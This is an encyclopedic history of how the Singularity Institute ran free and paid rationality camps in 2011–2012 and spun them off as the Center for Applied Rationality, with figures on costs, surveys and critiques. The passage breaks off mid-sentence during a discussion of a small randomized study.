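# How the Singularity Institute started the Center for Applied Rationality, 2011–2013

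## Why an AI research charity taught rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that started in 2012 to teach people how to form more accurate beliefs and act on their goals more effectively. It grew out of the Singularity Institute (SI), a small charity in Berkeley, California, that studied the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. In 2011 SI paid for and taught residential camps on clear thinking. It spent 2012 building CFAR as a separate organization to take over the teaching, and CFAR was independent by the end of that year.

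The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the institute's mission as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and its staff already hoped to hand the teaching of rationality to someone else. They taught it mostly because, in early 2011, they thought they were short of people more than money.

### The institute in early 2011

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SI in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. By 2011 its central concern was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. SI's staff expected that machines would one day surpass people at designing AI and then improve their own intelligence very quickly. Such machines could do enormous good if their goals were stable and beneficial, but could otherwise be a catastrophe. SI used "Friendly AI"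 to mean both advanced AI designed to have reliably beneficial goals and the research meant to make that possible. One of the main open questions was how to build a system that can keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal.

Tyler Emerson ran the institute from 2004 to 2009, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In those years it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor. Michael Vassar then became president.

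In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities for donors, interviewed SI's staff about their work and its cost. He noted four full-time salaries: about $80,000 a year for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, $50,000 for Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, and $36,000 for Anna Salamon, who later helped to found CFAR. Three others got room and board plus $1,500 a month. Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications, and two researchers were preparing work for a conference on general AI at Google. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on topics such as nutrition, partly to show that "skill at making sense of the world" exists. So a good deal of the staff's time was already going to clear thinking in general rather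 than directly to AI.

The institute's most public activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on emerging technology that began in 2006 and drew about 1,000 people. The Summit had charged for admission since 2008 and by 2010 brought in slightly more than it cost.

The best outside look at SI's finances from this period is *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), for which Brandon Reinhart, a reader of the institute's website, went through its annual tax returns for 2002 to 2009. (SIAI stands for the charity's original name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.) He found a surplus in every year except 2008 and a heavy dependence on a few large donors, where he had expected losses and many small gifts. In 2007, Thiel and two others gave a total of $323,000. The 2009 return also listed a theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of the $631,794 in gross receipts that Willey reported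 to Karnofsky for that year. Reinhart judged the finances sound but noted that the reserves would not cover a year of spending.

In 2010 SI was a charity with a handful of employees and annual revenue of less than a million dollars. Its staff told Karnofsky that they spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the last year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show revenue of $914,898 and expenses of $644,669 for 2010. The tax figures are the more reliable ones, because the staff gave rough estimates and may not have meant the calendar year by "the last year".

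### What "rationality" meant on LessWrong

SI also reached the public through LessWrong, a discussion site it founded in 2009. The site's core texts were the Sequences, a large collection of essays by Yudkowsky on how to reason. By August 2011 SI counted more than 100,000 unique visitors a month and local discussion groups in London, New York, Paris and more than 20 other places.

The institute described rationality as a toolkit built from three fields. Cognitive science covers predictable errors in human judgment, probability theory covers how strongly to believe something given the evidence, and decision theory covers how to choose given one's beliefs and goals. On LessWrong, the word did not mean being cold or unemotional.

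One skill on the program for the first camp was applying Bayes' theorem to daily life. The theorem gives the rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ the evidence. Suppose a friend hasn't answered an email for a week, and you start to suspect that she is annoyed with you. Before the silence, you would have put the chance at 10%. She would go quiet for a week perhaps 60% of the time if annoyed and 20% of the time if merely busy. The revised chance that she is annoyed is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. The silence makes annoyance more likely, but she is still more likely to be busy. With practice, a person learns to ask how probable the same evidence would be if the worrying explanation were false, a question people tend to skip.

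Anna Salamon's *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020) traced the Sequences back to Yudkowsky's work on AI. He had asked how a computer system could form a "map" that matches the territory, and then asked the same about himself: would the process that produced his beliefs have produced different ones if different things were true?

### The visiting fellows

Before the camps, SI brought LessWrong readers in to live and work together. In the summer of 2009, 15 of them shared a big house in Santa Clara, according to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009), posted that December. Salamon was now inviting people to come on a rolling basis, with SI covering room and board, and airfare for those who needed it. She wrote of her own time with the group that "it felt like I was learning to think." One participant, a software developer from Sweden, wrote under the call that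 he had spent five weeks of his vacation there, working on the Summit's website and on a project for assigning probabilities to future events.

By early 2011 the program cost about $15,000 a month, a rate of $180,000 a year. That was more than a third of the spending SI's staff estimated for Karnofsky. They told him the program had mostly been a way to bring interesting people into contact with the institute for a few months, and that it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations".

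The visiting fellows program had a mixed record as a source of researchers. Reinhart's list of SI's output for 2009 includes a mathematical paper by Peter de Blanc, then a visiting fellow. By February 2011 de Blanc was on the staff as a research fellow, which is the path SI hoped for. But several papers planned for 2010 progressed slowly, and SI seems to have overestimated how easily skilled visitors could advance them.

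The fellows program in that form was to end in March 2011. Jasen Murray, who ran it, told Karnofsky that the next program would be a "Rationality Bootcamp" from June to mid-August. The camps were therefore a successor to the fellows program and shifted the emphasis from working on projects to training.

### The argument for paying

In April 2011, SI announced its first one-week camp with an FAQ that included the question "Why is the Singularity Institute paying for this?" SI answered that it aimed to reduce existential risk and needed "more rational, effective people", who could train to do the research, fund that or other work, or otherwise use their influence toward good outcomes. It added that earlier projects, especially the visiting fellows program, had shown that bringing people together could be fruitful.

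That answer leaves out several steps. Friendly AI research in 2011 concerned machines that did not exist, so researchers could not test an idea by building one and seeing whether it failed. Errors could survive for a long time, which made careful reasoning more important than in a field with quick experiments. People who reason that carefully and also care about the problem are rare. If the skill can be taught, a course could produce more of them, and students who don't become researchers can still help by giving money or gaining influence.

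SI needed the right people as well as money. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would let SI expand, the staff said they had no immediate plans to do so. They expected that a project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the right groundwork and team. They listed "evangelism" among their main activities and explained it as getting more people interested, to lay the groundwork for that team.

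The weakest step is the assumption that a short course can make someone a much better thinker. SI conceded in its announcement that a week "isn't long enough to learn rationality", and promised only to get people started. The fellows program is poor evidence for the assumption, because the people who came were already keen and able enough to give up weeks or months, and nobody can say how much the stay improved them. The claim about donors and influence is easier to believe, since it requires only that people leave the camp friendlier to SI than they arrived.

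Karnofsky's doubts concern the same weak step. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) had accepted that AI carried enormous risks and upsides but declined to call SI a strong opportunity for donors. In the February 2011 conversation he said that his view depended largely on whether SI's people had rare insight, capability and "general rationality". If they did, he argued, they ought to be able to produce achievements that would impress outsiders, such as patents, publications or commercial products. SI's staff replied that they were working on academic publication, and that they had often changed direction before a project could produce results. They were wary of commercial products because knowledge that helps to build general AI could also hasten a dangerous one. SI had reasons for lacking such achievements, but it was about to teach rationality to others without yet being able to show outsiders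 what its own rationality had produced.

Some of SI's supporters had argued that the stakes were so high that even a minuscule chance of success would justify giving. Karnofsky rejected this kind of argument, known as "Pascal's Mugging", and SI's staff said they did not rely on it either. By that standard, the case for the rationality camps needed a believable explanation of how teaching would reduce AI risk.

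### A different reason, given later

In her 2020 essay, Salamon described a more specific problem that the teaching was meant to solve. She wrote that when someone, even a rather good scientist, is introduced to questions about AI and the long-term future, often nothing much happens except "some random stuck nonsense intuitions". Her example was a person who says that AIs would never harm us because they are our offspring, and then asks about lunch. CFAR therefore built exercises for "having thoughts at all" on subjects where people normally copy their neighbors. In one, participants practiced noticing what they actually expected to happen, as opposed to what they would say they believed. They started with everyday plans and could then try it on AI.

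Salamon's 2020 explanation differs from what SI said in 2011. In February of that year, the staff talked to GiveWell about contact, interest and donations. In April they told applicants that the world needed more effective people, in research or out of it. Salamon's explanation is about how well people reason about AI, and by that standard a camp that produced many donors who still could not do so would have failed. The three accounts are compatible, and SI may well have held all of them at once. But Salamon was looking back on years of CFAR's work, including exercises developed after the first camps, so her account is weaker evidence of SI's thinking in early 2011 than the statements from that year.

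Salamon also reported a harm missing from the 2011 announcement. People have habits that protect them from nonsense, such as saying "I don't know" when they lack good evidence, and some of those habits get in the way of thinking about AI risk. Teachers who are trying to help can end up disabling them. She guessed that this had happened a fair amount. If so, a graduate who is newly concerned about AI may be reasoning better, or may just have become easier to persuade.

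### A donor's question

In the comments on the April announcement, a reader who was interested "especially as a donor" asked how SI expected graduates to reduce existential risk in practice, and whether it had a long-term plan or was just trying some things out. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, another instructor, answered other questions in the discussion but not this one.

Another reader suggested that people who benefited from the camp would be far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives, even if they never did any research. The donor liked this better than the official answer. As an analogy, he described a cancer charity that could spend $10,000 directly on research or use it to invite potential donors to spend a day in a laboratory, which would produce no science but might bring in $100,000. A third participant was uncomfortable with running a course to raise money and preferred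 the broader aim of making people saner. The donor replied that he was still not sure the camp would reduce risk enough to justify its cost, and that SI should measure whether participants gave more afterward.

The only comparable figure at the time came from the staff, who said the fellows program had almost paid for itself. That is far below the tenfold return in the donor's example, but if donations did cover nearly all of the program's cost, any researchers it found cost SI almost nothing. The same discussion also included one small example of the mechanism. Reinhart, who had not given to SI before, pledged there to pay for a stranger's flight to the camp. Before paying the $275, he read eight years of SI's tax returns to decide whether to give more, and he concluded in his examination that he should.

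## The free camps of 2011

In the summer of 2011 the Singularity Institute (SI) held two free rationality camps in Berkeley, a one-week minicamp followed by a Boot Camp of about ten weeks. SI had planned only the Boot Camp, but many readers of the first announcement said they couldn't give up a whole summer. The house SI rented came with a free extra week at the start, so it used that week for the minicamp.

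### The minicamp

SI announced the camp on 24 April in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (Salamon, 2011), for 28 May to 4 June. It paid for tuition, meals and a bed in a shared room. Participants had to get to Berkeley themselves, though SI offered a limited number of scholarships for flights. Despite the short notice, 91 people applied in the first four days or so, and 112 in the end, for just over 20 places. (Anna Salamon later gave the number admitted as 25.)

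The announcement named three instructors. Salamon was a full-time employee who had worked at SI since 2008, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Luke Muehlhauser, known on LessWrong as "lukeprog", was still a Visiting Fellow. In *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), posted in August, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for donations to hire Muehlhauser full-time, and Salamon wrote there that SI could not have held the minicamp without Muehlhauser. The announcement listed the third instructor, Divia Melwani, without a position at SI. A few other people led single sessions, including Andrew Critch, who taught participants to change their own emotional reactions.

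About half of the teaching covered reasoning. Participants practiced rough numerical estimates, tested how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and set long-term and short-term goals. Salamon taught a version of Bayes' theorem without numbers, in which a person asks what the world would look like if a claim were true, what it would look like if the claim were false, and what it actually looks like. Muehlhauser taught how to get into an unfamiliar subject quickly by starting with review articles and Wikipedia.

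Muehlhauser had five three-hour sessions for body language, fashion and social courage. He promised applicants that he would leave out the popular claim that words carry only 7% of what people communicate, which comes from a misreading of two 1967 studies. The announcement also offered karaoke and an inside look at SI.

### The value of information

Many participants liked an exercise on the "value of information", according to a reply from SI under *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (Salamon, 2012), the announcement of the next year's paid camps. The LessWrong writer Vaniver defines the term as how much the answer to a question can improve a decision. The exercise covered how to calculate this and gave participants practice in noticing scale: how much something costs, how long it lasts and how often it happens.

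An invented example shows the calculation. A woman's drive to work takes 30 minutes. She hears of another route and thinks there is a 30% chance that it would take 22 minutes and a 70% chance that it would take 38. The new route would take 33.2 minutes on average, so if she had to choose now and never change, she should keep the old one. But she can also try the new route once and then stick with whichever is faster. In that case, her expected time on each later trip is

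$$0.3 \times 22 + 0.7 \times 30 = 27.6 \text{ minutes}$$

The information therefore saves her an average of 30 − 27.6 = 2.4 minutes per trip, and getting it takes an average of 3.2 extra minutes, once. At 460 trips a year, she can expect to save about 18 hours in the first year. If she were going to make only one more trip after the experiment, she should expect to lose time. Only the number of trips differs between the two cases, not the odds, which is easy to overlook when the new route looks like a bad choice on any given morning.

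### The Boot Camp

Jasen Murray, who had run the Visiting Fellows program, organized the longer camp. His March announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp* (Murray, 2011), offered free room, board and airfare for ten weeks. Six days a week, participants would get up, meditate, cook, exercise and attend lectures together. They would learn to bet at the right odds and to take account of what other people know. They would also learn to draw, in order to notice details they normally missed, and practice "Rejection Therapy", making requests they expected people to refuse. Murray promised to run A/B tests on the participants to find out which training activities worked best, and so to "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training".

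Vaniver, commenting under the announcement, doubted that SI could fill the time. Ten weeks at the pace of US Army basic training comes to 660 hours, while a standard college course has 42 hours of class. He suggested that SI start with a one-week camp to find the problems. SI did run a one-week camp first, thanks to the free week in the house, but had almost no time to learn from it, because the minicamp ended on a Saturday and Boot Camp classes started the following Wednesday, 8 June.

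That date comes from *The first four days* (2011), a blog post by John Faben, who lived in the house with ten other participants. The *Timeline* puts the start in mid-June. Another participant recalled that most of the group were college-aged and that the oldest was 29.

Faben's post is the best record of what the classes were like. On the first day Murray talked about meditation for roughly an hour, and the group then practiced noticing their breathing, bodily sensations, thoughts and emotions. Faben was suspicious of a session on "non-violent communication", a method for describing behavior and feelings without judging them, because the presenter claimed a lot for a technique supported by few published studies. For Rejection Therapy he asked strangers to swap T-shirts with him and went into at least three shops to ask for free ice cream. He enjoyed it but doubted it was useful.

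Salamon's classes were closer to the Sequences. In one game, everybody guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, heard the others' guesses and reasons, and then guessed again, to feel what it was like to change their minds. Faben thought he moved too little toward the others' answers, but the group "didn't keep proper records", so he couldn't check. In another game, pairs had to defend their guesses in a heated argument and notice how it felt to rationalize. Faben and his partner couldn't do it, because neither cared about an answer they could look up in seconds. He got more out of an exercise in giving the real cause of a belief instead of an argument for it. His example was his belief that he was typing in Arial, which he held partly because he remembered disliking the previous font and changing it.

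After four days, Faben expected to enjoy the summer but was "slightly skeptical about learning much" from the lessons. Salamon replied under the post that he might do better to try the exercises wholeheartedly first and judge them afterward. She added that SI was running the Boot Camp mostly to learn how to run such programs, and that if it worked, it would be because participants actively shaped it. Her advice was reasonable for a student, but it made the teaching harder to evaluate, since anyone who got nothing out of an exercise might not have tried hard enough. The A/B tests could have helped, but SI cited no results from them when readers pressed it for evidence over the following year.

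SI came to think that the Boot Camp had gone worse than the minicamp. Yudkowsky wrote in the spring of 2012 that it had been "less successful". In the same exchange, someone at SI, probably Yudkowsky again, explained that SI had tried two experiments and was repeating the first that year because it "worked better".

A Boot Camp participant offered two explanations. The group was younger and had less going on in their lives because only people with a free summer could come, and sharing a crowded house became unpleasant after a few weeks. Another reader answered that this could explain why the Boot Camp was less fun, but not why it taught less, since young people with few commitments should, if anything, have had more to gain. SI replied that some managers had performed worse than others, and declined to go into detail because of the social consequences.

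The reader's objection is serious because Boot Camp participants got many times more teaching than the minicampers did. If the teaching made the minicamp work, ten weeks of it should have worked better than one, unless bad management cancelled the difference. The result fits at least as well with the idea that much of the minicamp's effect came from spending an exciting week among like-minded people.

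### What the camps cost

SI's total spending on the two camps is unknown. ProPublica's summary of SI's tax returns gives figures only for the institute as a whole.

As a very rough estimate, the two camps together may have cost around $50,000 before salaries, or about a tenth of the yearly spending that SI's staff had estimated for Karnofsky. This could easily be off by a factor of two. The Visiting Fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, and at that rate the ten-week Boot Camp would have cost about $35,000. In 2012 SI put lodging and meals at a retreat center at $90 to $115 per person per night. At those prices a week for 25 people would cost $16,000 to $20,000, and the minicamp must have cost less because the rent was free.

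SI said in 2012 that the minicamp had "paid for itself" through later donations from participants, who it thought would "plausibly" have given much less without meeting its staff in person. It published no amounts. People who fly to California for a week with a charity are more likely than most to donate to it anyway, so SI's claim depends heavily on the assumption that these participants would otherwise have given much less.

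### The exit survey

On the last day of the minicamp, participants filled in an anonymous survey. SI told them that accurate answers would help it more than positive ones. These are the main results, on a scale from zero to ten, with the highest averages first:

| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to have come | 9.3 | 10 |
| Liked spending time with the other participants | 8.8 | 9 |
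| More motivated to change own emotions and dispositions | 8.3 | 9 |
| More motivated to learn epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| More motivated to gain social skills | 7.7 | 8 |
| Gained social skills | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Life will go significantly differently | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Epistemic rationality has improved | 6.9 | 7 |
| More skilled at changing own emotions and dispositions | 6.3 | 7 |

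Participants clearly had a very good week. They rated their motivation higher than their progress in all three areas where the survey asked about both, which fits SI's promise that a week would only get people started.

The survey is much weaker evidence that anyone became more rational. It had no control group, so nobody can tell what the same people would have said after a week of something else. They answered before going home, when they could only guess whether their lives would change. SI had also picked them from a large pool of applicants who already liked LessWrong. And people's ratings of their own reasoning depend on the judgment that the camp was supposed to improve.

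The scale is a problem too. One reader complained that the median answer on such scales is around 7 for almost anything. SI replied that it had noticed something similar at its weekly practice sessions in 2012, where ratings on feedback forms hardly varied with how much people seemed to enjoy themselves. If people write 7 when they have no strong opinion, the answers on epistemic rationality are not very informative.

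Before the camp, the participants and a comparison group filled in a long survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships, which SI planned to repeat a year later to measure the camp's effects. The comparison group were applicants who had passed the first screening but failed the last one. A reader pointed out that if the admitted group did better over the year, this might only show that SI was good at spotting promising people. Salamon agreed that the groups differed. She said SI had considered admitting people at random, but for its first attempt it chose the 25 it wanted most. She had marked the rejected applicants who came closest to admission, which would allow a somewhat fairer comparison. With 112 applicants, SI could have picked the best 50 and admitted 25 of them at random. In the spring of 2012, with the year almost up, Yudkowsky wrote that SI didn't yet have anyone to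 do the minicamp follow-up.

### "Wildly successful"

SI advertised the result before the follow-up. In its summer 2011 fundraising drive, which matched donations up to $125,000, it listed a "wildly successful Rationality Minicamp" among its achievements. The LessWrong user SilasBarta objected that he had seen no evidence for this beyond SI's word and a few personal reports. He asked, "If it actually were a failure, how would we know?" He also asked whether anyone at SI would admit it. Other readers voted his comment to the top of the discussion. He got no answer until he repeated the question in late August, in the comments on Yudkowsky's appeal for Muehlhauser.

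Salamon then posted the survey results and explained that by success she had meant something "more like a successful party or conference". She said it would be weird to conclude from the data that the camp had definitely created "new uber-rationalists". Muehlhauser pointed to the survey, testimonials and participants who had told him that the lessons stuck. He conceded that outsiders were right to be skeptical, since they had seen almost no evidence. SilasBarta asked how it could be too early for evidence but late enough to declare success.

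SilasBarta had the stronger argument. A donor who reads "wildly successful" in an appeal from a charity that wants to make people more rational will take it to mean more than that people had a good time. But when SI replied, it answered directly and claimed much less than the appeal had.

A former Visiting Fellow said that he too had left SI feeling that the experience would change his life. Most of the effects had faded within months, although he thought it had contributed to a lasting rise in his happiness.

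SilasBarta returned to the discussion in 2012, when SI used the survey to advertise the paid camps. He asked whether there was any evidence he would be glad he went that a Christian retreat couldn't produce just as easily. SI's short answer was that he would be able to explain the math behind what he did. Another reader argued that any experience that changes what people value will tend to leave them glad of it, so being glad doesn't show that the change was good. Several readers suggested better questions, such as whether the camp would be worthwhile by the values a person held before going.

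Brandon Reinhart, who had examined SI's tax returns before attending the minicamp, had been to Christian retreats when he was younger. He remembered the retreats' repeated appeals to emotion and guilt, and said the minicamp had none. If anything, he thought SI had talked too little about AI. A year later, he was using Salamon's three questions at his job at the game company Valve, where he had also helped start meetings to make predictions before new features were released.

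Other attendees were similarly positive after a year. A doctoral student said that he had gone from about five hours of research a day to ten, changed his advisor and won a $24,000 grant, though he had taught some sessions himself and was about to teach more. One participant, who had kept in touch with almost everyone by Skype, reported that some had benefited dramatically, nearly all had benefited noticeably, and nobody had been harmed. These accounts are better evidence than the exit survey because they describe concrete changes that lasted. But people who gained little had less reason to write, and most people in their twenties go through changes in a year. One attendee listed concrete improvements, from new friends to no longer biting his nails. He also mentioned mental changes, but admitted that someone back from a religious retreat would report those too, in different words.

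Readers also asked to see the complaints. SI at first said the survey answers were confidential, then reread the ones about what hadn't worked, found nothing personal in them and put them online. In the discussion, attendees said the camp had become disorganized toward the end and had packed in too much material with too little practice. One found the rationalization game artificial, and another suspected it wasn't useful.

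Guy Srinivasan, an attendee and one of the backers of the 2011 matching fund, said he came "unsettlingly close" to accepting another participant's investment advice without looking for evidence against it. He had noticed the same tendency with meditation, which he had previously dismissed as mysticism. After several days among people who seemed unusually good at discarding bad ideas, he felt he had to take seriously whatever they recommended.

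## Building the new organization inside the institute

On 26 August 2011, around the time the Boot Camp ended, the Singularity Institute (SI) published a strategic plan proposing to stop running camps and "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that it could focus on Friendly AI research. Luke Muehlhauser had spent more than a hundred hours on the plan as an intern, and SI's board ratified it.

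SI listed the new organization among the ways to run itself better, alongside publishing its tax returns and having staff keep work logs. The new organization would take over the teaching, and SI would continue to benefit from it as it had from the camps. Under a different heading, SI wrote that it needed "a larger community of critical thinkers" for recruiting, projects and fundraising.

### Why SI kept the Summit

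When the Singularity Institute (2011) invited comments on the plan on LessWrong, one reader asked why it wasn't also spinning off the Singularity Summit, if the point was to focus on Friendly AI. The reader suggested, as a "slightly-bad faith interpretation", that some people inside SI might oppose keeping the training while nobody opposed keeping the Summit. SI replied that it might spin off the Summit later, but that spinning off the training had priority and the staff generally agreed on this. As its reason, it cited another reader's comment that rationality training could grow much more than SI's other work, perhaps into a self-supporting program in every major city, and would then take over SI's attention.

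Money was probably part of the reason too. The Summit already made a small profit, whereas the camps had been free and took up a lot of staff time. A third reader pointed out that SI's donors expected their money to go toward AI. The reader added that many people who like careful thinking, including atheists and skeptics, saw the Singularity as another fringe belief, so teaching rationality under SI's name would put them off.

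The worry about fringe beliefs best explains why the Summit could stay. Someone put off by talk of the Singularity wouldn't have bought a ticket to the Singularity Summit anyway, but might well have come to a course on decision-making.

SI soon adopted a version of this argument. Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 and started monthly progress reports, which the institute's website now carries under its later name, MIRI. In the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), he wrote that working on both AI risk and rationality education produced "branding confusion". He cited the strategic plan for this, but SI had mentioned only focus there, not branding. He also expected the new organization, which the staff called "Rationality Org" for the time being, to "bring significant funding toward existential risk reduction". SI hoped to launch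 it in late 2012 or early 2013.

These two hopes conflicted somewhat. The new organization had to look independent of AI to clear up the confusion, but to raise money for existential risk, it needed a fair number of its students to end up caring about AI or something similar. Both could happen if, as SI's staff believed, people who learn to reason better tend to conclude that AI matters.

Their one encouraging example was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction Yudkowsky was publishing, whose hero thinks like a scientist. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser estimated that it was responsible for a fifth to a quarter of the money SI raised in its summer 2011 drive. But those readers gave to the organization that employed the author. Muehlhauser also said that after the split people would be able to support either organization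 without the other, so a grateful student of Rationality Org might well give to Rationality Org rather than to SI.

### Staff and lessons

Jasen Murray, who had run the Boot Camp, left at the end of the summer of 2011 to start a business. Anna Salamon and Yudkowsky took over the planning, with some help from Muehlhauser. Rationality Org was meant to free SI for research, but planning it took up the time of Salamon, who also wrote papers on AI risk, and Yudkowsky, SI's best-known researcher. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky would return to AI full-time once Rationality Org had launched.

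Salamon and Yudkowsky spent even more time on the lessons than on the design of the organization. They wrote a lesson, tried it on a group, revised it and tried it again. In December 2013 CFAR estimated that its staff had cut the time needed to develop a decent class this way from about 40 hours to about eight.

By February 2012 the team was testing lessons every week, according to the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012). It had produced a sample lesson on sunk costs, with a presentation and exercise booklets. A sunk cost is money or effort you can't get back. If you have paid $60 for a concert ticket and wake up ill, the $60 is gone whether you go or not, so the choice should depend only on whether you would enjoy the evening. Most people accept this when they hear it but still go to the concert, so the team wanted exercises as well as explanations.

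Julia Galef, later CFAR's president, and Michael Smith, known as Valentine, began working with Salamon under SI around the turn of the year. Andrew Critch, who had taught a session at the 2011 minicamp, joined as an instructor around the same time. Salamon, Galef and Smith each earned $3,000 a month, the same amount SI had paid Salamon a year earlier.

On 29 March 2012, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the team announced a prize for exercises that teach particular thinking skills. Yudkowsky described a skill on LessWrong and asked readers to invent ways to practice it. Early requests included exercises in being specific and in checking whether an action will bring about what you want. The team awarded several prizes. The organizers were asking for help with a known weakness, since attendees of the 2011 minicamp had complained that it had too much material and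 too little practice.

The project's name changed from "Rationality Org" to "Rationality Group", and the team also used "Center for Modern Rationality" for a while. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) announced the final name, the Center for Applied Rationality.

### Three paid camps

SI held three minicamps in 2012. The first two ran from 11 to 13 May and from 22 to 24 June and cost $650 each. The third ran from 21 to 28 July and cost $1,500. In *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, Salamon said she expected about two dozen people at each and promised five hours of core sessions a day, mostly exercises. She asked applicants to have read at least fifteen of Yudkowsky's main essays. She also invited people who might want to teach or design lessons for the new organization, since the team hoped to find some of its staff among the participants.

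One reader wanted a breakdown of the costs, to show that the camps weren't a disguised fundraiser for SI. Salamon had already written that the fees wouldn't sustain the camps in the long run. She mentioned a staff of about five who worked for over a month before each camp, most of them for $3,000 a month. SI replied in the comments that lodging and meals cost about $115 per person per night and that a three-day camp included four nights.

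The rough budget below uses these figures and assumes 24 participants who all pay the full fee and five staff who each work for exactly one month. The announcement didn't say how many nights the long camp included, so the budget assumes nine, one more than the number of days, because the short camps also had one more night than days.

| | Three-day camp | Eight-day camp |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $15,600 | $36,000 |
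| Lodging and meals | $11,040 | $24,840 |
| Left over for pay | $4,560 | $11,160 |
| Staff pay | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Shortfall | $10,440 | $3,840 |

SI or its donors therefore had to find about $10,000 for each short camp. The real gap was probably larger, because SI offered some scholarships, preparation took more than a month, and the budget leaves out payroll taxes, supplies and beds for the staff. But part of the staff's time went into reusable lessons. At $90 a night, the lowest price Salamon mentioned, the shortfall drops to about $8,000.

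The long camp came much closer to paying for itself because preparation cost about the same for eight days as for three. To break even on a short camp, SI would have had to charge about $1,085. By the end of 2013, CFAR was charging $3,900 for a four-and-a-half-day workshop and expected each one in the Bay Area to bring in about $25,000 before counting staff time and office rent.

Participants seem to have been happy with the first camp. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012) described it as "very positively received" and better than the staff had expected. This reception was not very surprising given the 2011 exit survey.

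### SPARC

The summer's other program was more closely connected to SI's research. In the strategic plan, SI had said that if its fundraising grew by $500,000, it would run a two-week summer program for young people who had done very well in mathematics or computing competitions. The students would learn decision theory and related subjects and try some research, and a few might later join the staff.

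A shorter version took place within a year. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) brought mathematically gifted high school students to the University of California, Berkeley, from 6 to 13 August 2012. SI and CFAR co-sponsored it, and Paul Christiano, an SI research associate, was a main organizer. In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Christiano said it had drawn "many of the very best high school mathematicians". About half the program covered LessWrong-style rationality, and the rest covered the mathematics of probability.

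In its April progress report, published in early May, SI told supporters that SPARC was a major step toward finding "elite young math talent" for its research. Christiano, writing afterward, stressed that it would help CFAR reach a wider audience and gain a good reputation. Both could be true, but high school students were years away from doing research, so SPARC could do little for SI's research in the short run. It was also expensive. SI published no figure for 2012, but the 2013 program cost CFAR about $50,000, not counting staff time, and two companies covered $20,000 of that.

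### Karnofsky's critique

Just before the first paid camp, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Much of the essay is about AI, but he also questioned whether SI's staff were qualified to teach rationality. He knew SI was setting up a separate group to teach it.

Karnofsky thought that SI and its supporters often implied that they were more rational than other people, or at least understood rationality better, and he had seen no compelling evidence of either. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with little in them. But he compared them to pleasant essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't show that the author could play. As in his 2011 interview with the staff, he wanted achievements that would impress outsiders, and he now added awards, wealth and power to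 his examples.

He also thought misplaced confidence was already doing harm. If SI's staff believed critics were just less rational, they would have little reason to improve their arguments and would tend to hire people who agreed with them. He complained that the staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training instead of AI. If they hoped that making people more rational would win SI's mission more support, he argued, it was even more important to test whether SI's views really came from superior rationality, and he saw no such tests.

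Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's complaints. He generally thought they were either correct, especially those about how SI had been run in the past, or wrong for reasons SI had never clearly explained in writing. He disagreed more about rationality. He thought Karnofsky overestimated how closely it correlates with worldly success, and pointed out that LessWrong readers had done very well on standard tests of reasoning. In 2013, CFAR similarly reported that people at a LessWrong meetup had scored close to the maximum. But those scores don't show that reading LessWrong improved anyone's reasoning, because people who already reason well are more likely to enjoy such a site.

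Many LessWrong readers agreed with Karnofsky. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* reprinted this part of the essay for discussion, and one reader called it "harsh but true" in the comments. Another, who had often read on the site that donating to SI was a good idea, found the essay very persuasive.

The basketball comparison is a fair criticism of SI's confidence in itself but a weaker one of the camps, because plenty of good coaches were mediocre players. SI's staff could have taught useful exercises even if they were unremarkable thinkers, and the way to find out whether the exercises were useful was to look at the students.

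### A small randomized study

In the summer of 2012, the team chose at random which of some minicamp applicants could come. Fifteen people got in, and 17 formed the control group. Both groups filled in surveys before the camps and again about a year later, and the team also asked their friends questions about them. This method was a big improvement on 2011, when SI had compared the people it most wanted with the ones it had turned down.

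CFAR summarized the results in its December 2013 fundraising appeal. A year after attending, participants showed no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise compared with the controls. They did rate themselves as more relaxed and less nervous (p = 0.002) and as more capable of solving their problems (p = 0.007). CFAR also mentioned a much larger number of negative results.

The study was too small to say much about the outcomes that didn't change. With groups of 15 and 17, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its size, in standard deviations, is at least about

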